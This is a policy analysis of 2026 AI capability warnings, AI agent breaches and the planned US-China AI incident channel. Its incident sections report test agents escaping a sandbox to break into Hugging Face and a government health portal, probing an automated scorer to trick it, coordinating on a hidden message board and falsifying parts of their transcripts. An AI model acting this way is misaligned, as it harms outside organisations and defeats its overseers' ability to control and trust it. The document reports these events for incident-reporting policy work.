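| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First dated sign inside the company | 24 February: wide internal use begins | Early August: results of internal hacking tests |
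| Company announces the capability | 7 April, 42 days later | 7 August, a few days later |
| First outside users | 7 April, selected partners | 3 September, selected organisations |
| Independent results | AISI in April, METR's chart on 8 May | ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September, Zero Energy on 1 December |

The 42 days for Mythos Preview are a minimum. Anthropic had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, and it held its first 24-hour safety review before releasing the model to its own staff. METR, Epoch AI and some government bodies tested it before the announcement, so a few governments probably had earlier warning than the public, though China presumably did not.

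Anthropic could also have kept quiet for longer. It had decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the general public, and this was the first time it had published a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, for a model it was holding back. A foreign government could not count on another company publishing one in the same situation.

OpenAI moved much faster once it had its results. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its safety rules. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the release two days later. By publishing its warning before the rating was confirmed, OpenAI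 gave everyone else 25 more days' notice.

This comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, because it counts OpenAI's time from a test and Anthropic's from the start of internal use. OpenAI's announcements don't give the date its staff began using Astra, and the model may have had the same abilities for weeks before anyone measured them. The August notice also contained no scores, so a foreign reader could not have judged how serious the matter was.

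OpenAI's rule sets a fixed threshold, so applying it does not require agreement about trends. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A fixed threshold would probably be a better trigger for an international warning than a break in a trend, although the two sides could still dispute what "many" means.

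Independent confirmation came slowly, partly because AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident in August. It had only just resumed most of them when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October. The pause covered at least part of the weeks in which OpenAI announced and released Astra, so a warning system that relied on AISI alone would have lacked those tests for some of that time.

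Testers also depend on developers for access and, often, for permission to publish. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days and called its evaluation preliminary. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. A rival government would be reading a text the company had already checked for information useful to competitors.

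The Anthropic assessment also shows how much outsiders can miss when they study only released models. With unreleased models included, Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier estimate, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could believe there had been one step up at Mythos Preview and no change in the pace since.

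### Testing the other side's models

Western governments can examine Chinese models more easily than China can examine the best American ones. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and test it for as long as they like without telling the developer. AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested DeepSeek's models, and METR has published time horizons for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

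These tests would give fairly good warning if a Chinese company released a model far above the trend. But they cover only released models, and the company could have a better one in its laboratory. The narrowing gap is still informative, because the best closed models were improving very quickly in 2026 and the Chinese models must have been improving even faster to catch up by several months.

The gap also lets a state that learns of a jump in a closed American model estimate when a similar capability will be available to almost anyone, including its own companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, expects hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear in freely available models during 2027. Such an estimate might make the jump less alarming in the long run, although several months could still feel like a long time in a crisis.

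Chinese testers had no such access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, so they had to rely on what Anthropic, AISI and METR published about it. Chinese laboratories do assess the risks of the models they can access. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment that set "yellow lines" as early-warning levels below the "red lines" that no model should cross. It found no model over the yellow line for hacking, but that finding predates Mythos Preview and is out of date. The two levels resemble OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", which suggests that American and Chinese developers already think about thresholds in similar ways.

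### Watching what people do with the models

Test tasks are tidier than real work, so evidence from everyday use is a valuable check on test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some from the company's laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Results were uneven, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some kinds of software.

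Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures to argue that real ability is growing much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. The chart does seem to overstate the level of ability, since a model with a time horizon of many hours should succeed on more than 46% of tasks of two to four hours. The growth rate is less certain, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate would understate the progress. The figures also come from inside the company, so a rival would have them only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

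The signs a rival state can observe on its own are mostly indirect. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and its partners use the model to find and repair such flaws. A sudden wave of security updates might therefore be an early sign that some company has a much better model. But companies also issue many updates for ordinary reasons, and by the time a wave was obvious, the model would have been in use for a while.

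Attacks are the most visible kind of use. By December 2026, AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Investigators may be able to tell from an intruder's speed and methods that AI was involved, but they would still not know whether a new model had appeared or an attacker had made better use of an old one.

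## Reporting unintended behaviour: the AI agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and nine days passed before anyone knew whose agents they were. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health portal, and the government found out 83 days later. Neither break-in appears to have done lasting damage, and the governments concerned were not rivals. The two cases still show how soon someone could have alerted a rival state, and how much of the alert would have been guesswork.

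### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. It had switched off the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no route to the open internet.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several early warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent messaging others and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity caused a server to fail. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, although the managers handling the failure did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

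The sequence from there was as follows:

- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack. The company knew that an AI agent system had carried it out, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. It had already told law enforcement.
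- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the ExploitGym test. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies compared their evidence and made the connection.
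- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its full report, and outside investigators published theirs.

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face, the victim of its own agents, for reassurance. Each company already had part of the answer. Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI found them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. Once the companies compared these details, they connected the two investigations in less than a day.

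OpenAI disclosed the rest gradually. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. At a security conference on 5 August, it revealed the agents' secret message board, according to Fortune (2026).

### Ruling out an order

The evidence of 20 July showed whose computers the attack had come from, but investigators needed the agents' own records to establish whether a person had directed it.

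OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

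A figure in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. One would expect this if agents with no legitimate way to pass were looking for another way. A person directing an attack on Hugging Face would have had no obvious reason to rely on the agents with previously unsolved tasks.

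The investigation had limits that a suspicious government would notice. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that no important removals went undisclosed. METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account. To read the transcripts, it relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as "often-unreliable". The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded.

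The case for an accident is still strong. Inventing more than a thousand long transcripts that fit one another and Hugging Face's records would take a lot of work, and OpenAI's account was embarrassing to OpenAI. But nearly all the evidence about intent came from the files of one American company.

The account of the motive also changed. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. Five weeks later METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI, in a summary the same day, still described the search for solutions as a primary driver. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but in an alert between rivals, correcting a confident first explanation could make the receiver doubt the rest of the alert.

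Hugging Face's evidence could not rule out espionage. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf noticed that the intruder was looking at cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a criminal could sell, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. That makes ordinary crime less likely, but a foreign intelligence service might want the same datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. If a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, he said, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and indictments or sanctions would eventually follow.

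Some cases fall between an accident and an order. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. In an earlier test that KQED describes, a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system. The model escaped and then reached the wider internet, which went beyond the challenge. A military agent sent against one network might similarly stray into another. The government that sent it could truthfully say that nobody ordered the second break-in, but this would leave out the order that led to it. A complete alert would have to include the agent's original instructions, which a government would be very reluctant to reveal for a military operation.

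### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency's site, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents the government gave to parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States.

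The agent obtained unpublished statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI and the government know, no patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion.

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in (84 by the American date). OpenAI had been unaware of the incident for 54 of those days. It spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", it said in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts would justify waiting a day or two, but a company can state in its first notice that the facts are uncertain.

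The notice then moved slowly within the government. OpenAI had emailed it to an address for public reports of security flaws, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw was real. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

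Even then, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the responsible minister told reporters the government became confident after a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. The email had given OpenAI's version accurately enough, but the agency had to check it against its own records, as any government receiving such a report would.

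Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Hugging Face's prompt announcement had alerted OpenAI to the attack, but a government that has been breached may prefer to investigate in private. If it does, the developer loses one of its best chances to recognise its own agent from a victim's description of the attack.

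### How long each warning took

Other companies had such incidents too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time. According to Mission Local, another case became public only because of the press, when Reuters in September linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

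| Case | Break-in | Developer discovered it | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July, by the victim, with the source unknown | 16 July (5 days); source named 21 July (10 days) |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July (up to 4 months) |
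| OpenAI and the German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | September (3 to 4 months) |

Each count of days begins at the start of the break-in. The Hugging Face case was the fastest because the company noticed the attack on its own and could compare evidence with OpenAI. The portal's operators did not notice the break-in, so they depended entirely on OpenAI's later review.

These are also only the cases that came to light. KQED pointed out in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers had disclosed no such events, which did not mean that none had happened. Some of these companies may not have looked. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites.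 A search that large makes a negative result more informative, but it can only find behaviour that the company knows how to look for.

### If the victim had been a Chinese hospital

If the agents had instead broken into a hospital in Shanghai on 11 July, its staff would first have seen thousands of rapid actions, many coming through online services in the United States. They could probably have worked out within days that an AI system was responsible. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, using a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data. The hospital could have run the same model on its own computers.

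Chinese officials might then have asked Washington what was going on. An American official who checked with every AI company on 12 July would have learned nothing useful, because OpenAI did not yet know. If the official had replied that no American company was involved, that would have been sincere but false, and OpenAI's discovery eight days later would have made it look like a lie. A safer reply would have been that nobody knew yet and that the companies were searching their records.

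A useful alert would contain instructions for the hospital on how to stop the attack and an explanation for Beijing of what caused it. The Hugging Face case shows roughly when the information for each would have become available.

| What Beijing would want to know | When the equivalent fact was available in July and August |
|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | By 16 July (day 5) |
| Whose agent was it, and what was its task? | 20–21 July (days 9 and 10) |
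| Which other services did it use? | Partial list on 28 July (day 17) |
| Has the developer shut it down? | Containment began on 20 July (day 9); staff shut down the last known copy from the model family on 29 July (day 18) |
| Did anyone order it? | OpenAI's first account on 21 July (day 10); outside findings on 26 August (day 46) |

On the first day, Beijing would have had only the hospital's evidence. By the end of the week it might have known that the intruder was an AI agent, but not whose it was, what it was trying to do or whether it was still active. The week would have been uncomfortable for both governments, especially if the hospital had cancelled operations or patients had died.

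The real timetable may also be too optimistic for this example. OpenAI knew of the attack because Hugging Face had announced it, and the two companies could speak directly. A Chinese ministry might have kept the attack secret. OpenAI would then have found unfamiliar Chinese credentials on 20 July and had to decide whom to contact. Its email to Services Australia is not an encouraging precedent. Chinese officials would also have had to decide how much evidence to show an American company, since details of the intrusion could reveal weaknesses in their networks.

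It would therefore make sense to send the first alert before all the facts were known. On 20 July it could have named the company and the test, listed the accounts and server addresses the agents had used, and stated which systems were still under investigation. With that list, the hospital's staff could have searched their records immediately. The alert could also have reported that OpenAI had so far found no sign that anyone had ordered the breach, and promised an update at a fixed time. The hospital could not have checked a bare assurance that the breach was an accident, although that would have been quicker to write.

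### Who has to report

Any alert through the planned US-China incident channel would depend on domestic reporting laws, which differ in who must report, what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Rules | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | AI developer | A "critical safety incident", mostly one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
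| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | AI developer | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a general AI model that poses systemic risk | A serious incident, which usually requires confirmed harm | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Operator of the attacked network | An incident above a set level of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

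The Chinese rules require the operator of the attacked network to report within hours, while the American and European rules give the developer days or weeks. In the hospital example, Beijing could have known about a serious intrusion the same day, but Washington might not have been entitled to a report at all. The Chinese rules would not obviously help the United States if a Chinese developer's agent escaped and attacked an American company, because the duty to report falls on the victim.

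California's law did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. A state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level, which an analysis by the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but not during evaluations. That exclusion matters because the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents all occurred in tests.

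A lower threshold would not have been enough. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email but 69 days after the break-in. A company can also argue about when it discovered an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could count the 15 days from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, but a strict regulator might count from the alarm of 27 June.

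California's reports are also confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), they are exempt from public records requests and go to the legislature and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but a federal office would still need to get the reports quickly and have permission to share parts of them with China.

For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to Australia's parliament in October and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had contacted law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but ten days after OpenAI's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)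 were still writing to ask for a briefing. In September OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, but the company itself decides when an incident is ready.

Australia may go further. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Companies would have to report such behaviour even if it caused no harm, so the rule could have covered the Medicare breach. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027 but has not yet set a reporting deadline or defined the behaviour that companies must report.

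The same review asks for options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Penalties would give companies a stronger reason to contain their agents, but they could also lead companies to consult lawyers before warning anyone. METR similarly worried during its investigation that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. Punishing late reporting more severely than the incident itself would probably help an international alert, at least when the behaviour was unintended and the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

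Even a duty to report immediately would have cut the 83-day delay in the Medicare case by only 29 days, because OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54. The company has since begun to monitor its tests as they run, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Australian hearing that this had allowed it to notify the New South Wales government of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours.

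## The US-China AI incident channel, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. By the end of November, they had not announced which events it would cover, which offices would run it or whether it was already operating. There was also no published procedure for US officials to warn China if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers.

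### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with this agreement. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since presumably neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the agreement did not oblige them to tell each other anything about their AI. They held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

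The two governments returned to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, but gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a fairly narrow project, in which the two countries would write a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to have something broader in mind when he urged both countries before the summit to "check brakes before setting off".

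An incident channel is more awkward for two rivals than keeping powerful models away from criminals, because each government has to report the failures of its own companies. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that both governments had recently become more worried about such failures. In their view, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of frontier models. The model also worried Chinese specialists. China had already put AI security incidents in its 2025 emergency plan, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

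Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took more than four months to start. On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm that a dialogue was weeks away. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, Phoenix Television reported.

### The talks in New York

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. The meeting lasted about eight hours, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, and also covered trade and investment. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" and that the two sides would form a "US-China AI dialogue". He told reporters that the mechanism would be for national security incidents and that he wanted more transparency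 between the two leading AI powers, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

Chinese officials disclosed less. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy. Four days later the commerce ministry confirmed that the first AI dialogue had taken place. It was part of the eighth round of US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

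Adding AI to an existing series of meetings that had the attention of both presidents was practical, but it put finance and trade officials in charge of a subject that also needs computer security experts and people who handle military crises. It also tied the AI talks to a relationship in which each government regularly threatens the other with economic penalties.

### The agreement of September

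Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its account of the results the next day. Both accounts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

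But the two sides described the dialogue differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents", but did not mention the new term.

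The American side made this change late, as Bessent had spoken of an "AI dialogue" in New York less than a week earlier. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new name, a polite answer that did not commit Chinese officials to using it themselves. On 28 September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

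The dispute over the name has been mostly harmless so far. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as another name for AI in general, so both governments are presumably talking about the same systems. Elsewhere, the term usually means an AI far more capable than any human. If the two sides agreed to report "SI incidents" without defining them, an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that an incident involving an ordinary coding agent did not qualify. A shared definition would solve this even if the governments never agreed on a name.

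The word "incident" covers an escaped agent or a stolen model, but not a laboratory finishing a much better model than anyone expected. The September agreement therefore seems to offer a way to explain accidents, but no obvious way to give notice of a capability jump.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries would alert each other directly to serious incidents and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

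The exchange on testing is the closest either government has publicly come to dealing with capability jumps. If each side knew how the other tested its models, it could better interpret a published score or a sudden claim of progress. But officials can explain a testing method without revealing results, so sharing methods would not by itself warn either side about a new model.

Xie Feng, speaking at the same dinner, called for cooperation on trade, technology and culture and for the two countries to carry out what their leaders had agreed, according to Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The report attributes the details about the incident channel only to Bessent. American officials have provided nearly all the public details since September, which makes it hard to judge how much of the plan Beijing has accepted.

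Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two leaders also agreed to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The same article reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", so Chinese state media evidently kept each leader's own term.

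The US government did not immediately publish its own account. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The report also raises the question of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether he would have to confirm every strike.

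Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His tone was friendlier than in September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead. But neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks to CNBC mention the incident channel. The leaders may have discussed it privately, but if they had finished it, they would probably have announced it, since the summit produced few other concrete results.

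### The missing November meeting

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. Their teams had reportedly met in person and online to settle the agenda, topics and attendees.

By 30 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place, and no results had become public. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. When an American and Chinese working group on farm trade met on 23 and 24 November, the Chinese commerce ministry announced it the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). AI is a more sensitive subject than farm products, but the governments could easily have issued a short statement if the dialogue had gone well.

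The Americans may also have counted the conversations in Shenzhen as the promised November meeting, because Bessent had said that the summit would advance the new dialogue. But Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in Caixin on 24 November, after the summit, still described the next round as due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them another opportunity to announce something.

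### What the channel still lacks

A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The problems that arose in the AI breaches of 2026 make these gaps clearer.

| Matter | What the governments have said publicly | What could go wrong without a rule |
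|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incidents", with no threshold | One side waits for proof of harm while the other expects a warning within hours |
| Named offices | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but no office runs the channel | A warning goes to an inbox that nobody is watching, as OpenAI's email to the Australian government did |
| Technical staff | Nothing | The official who receives the warning cannot tell an escaped agent from an ordinary software flaw |
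| Company duties | Nothing specific to the channel | The government has nothing to send because the developer has not reported the incident |
| Acknowledgement | Nothing | The sender does not know whether anyone has read the warning |
| Confidentiality | Nothing | The victim hides useful evidence, or the sender omits details that might leak |
| Follow-up | Nothing | A mistaken first explanation stands because nobody has to correct it |

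It is also unclear who would warn whom. Bessent described each side sending alerts about its own models. This would work if the developer noticed the problem first, but Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, so the channel would also have to carry questions from a victim.

The two governments could settle some of these matters quickly. Each could name an office, give it a telephone number and promise to confirm receipt of any message within an hour. They could do this before agreeing on what should trigger a warning. Officials would then have to judge when to send one, as leaders do with the Washington-Moscow hotline.

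### Who should answer the line

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run a small, voluntary channel for urgent technical information. They suggest that the State Department run the American side, with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has testing agreements with the leading American developers. A diplomat could therefore head the new office, with a deputy from CAISI who knows whom to call at each company.

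The Chinese foreign ministry would be the natural partner for the State Department, but Elmgren and Koh think it lacks technical expertise. They would pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and oversees security checks on models before release. CAC could also take the lead. It has technical staff and is close to the political leadership, which Elmgren and Koh consider an advantage because a notice could reach experts without passing through several layers of officials. But closeness to the leadership could also slow communication if staff felt they had to ask permission before every reply.

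Elmgren and Koh's proposal differs considerably from the present arrangement under Bessent and He. A Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier can reach a political agreement, but they are not going to answer a call in the middle of the night about an AI agent in a hospital network. The two approaches are compatible if the economic officials conclude the agreement and then hand the daily work to others. Elmgren and Koh deliberately avoid using the armed forces because China has a record of letting military contacts lapse during disputes. The existing defence telephone link is also slow, because callers must give 48 hours' notice.

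They want the channel to carry regular messages in calm periods, much as the nuclear centres do. The content of those messages is less obvious, because AI developers have no equivalent of scheduled missile tests to announce. The two offices could start with minor agent breaches that are already public, or with notices of large cyber tests that might produce unusual traffic.

Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, propose a larger structure that would grow in stages. A coordinating group would supervise several subgroups, bringing together technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives from both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence contacts would handle military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous vehicle that behaved dangerously near the other side's forces.

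Elmgren helped write both proposals, so they are probably best understood as parts of one plan. The small channel could start quickly, and the larger dialogue would define terms and learn from what went wrong. Whether companies should take part is still an open question. The developer has the records and can stop the agent, so its engineers would be useful in a technical discussion. But company representatives might be reluctant to explain an embarrassing failure in front of competitors and a foreign government.

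### What should count as an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised, is misused or behaves unexpectedly. The event must also endanger life or property seriously enough to call for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

The last condition would exclude most of the known cases of 2026. The Medicare breach apparently endangered nobody, and the response was neither urgent nor large. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. A high threshold keeps the channel from being overloaded with minor notices, but it would also give officials very little practice. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, which partly solves this problem. They base the tiers on a distinction by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing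 information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The Medicare case could then be shared as routine information instead of an emergency alert.

A lower threshold for unauthorised access, like the one Paul Triolo expects, would have covered both cases. It would also be quicker to apply, because a company can often tell that its agent entered a foreign network before it can tell how much harm the agent did.

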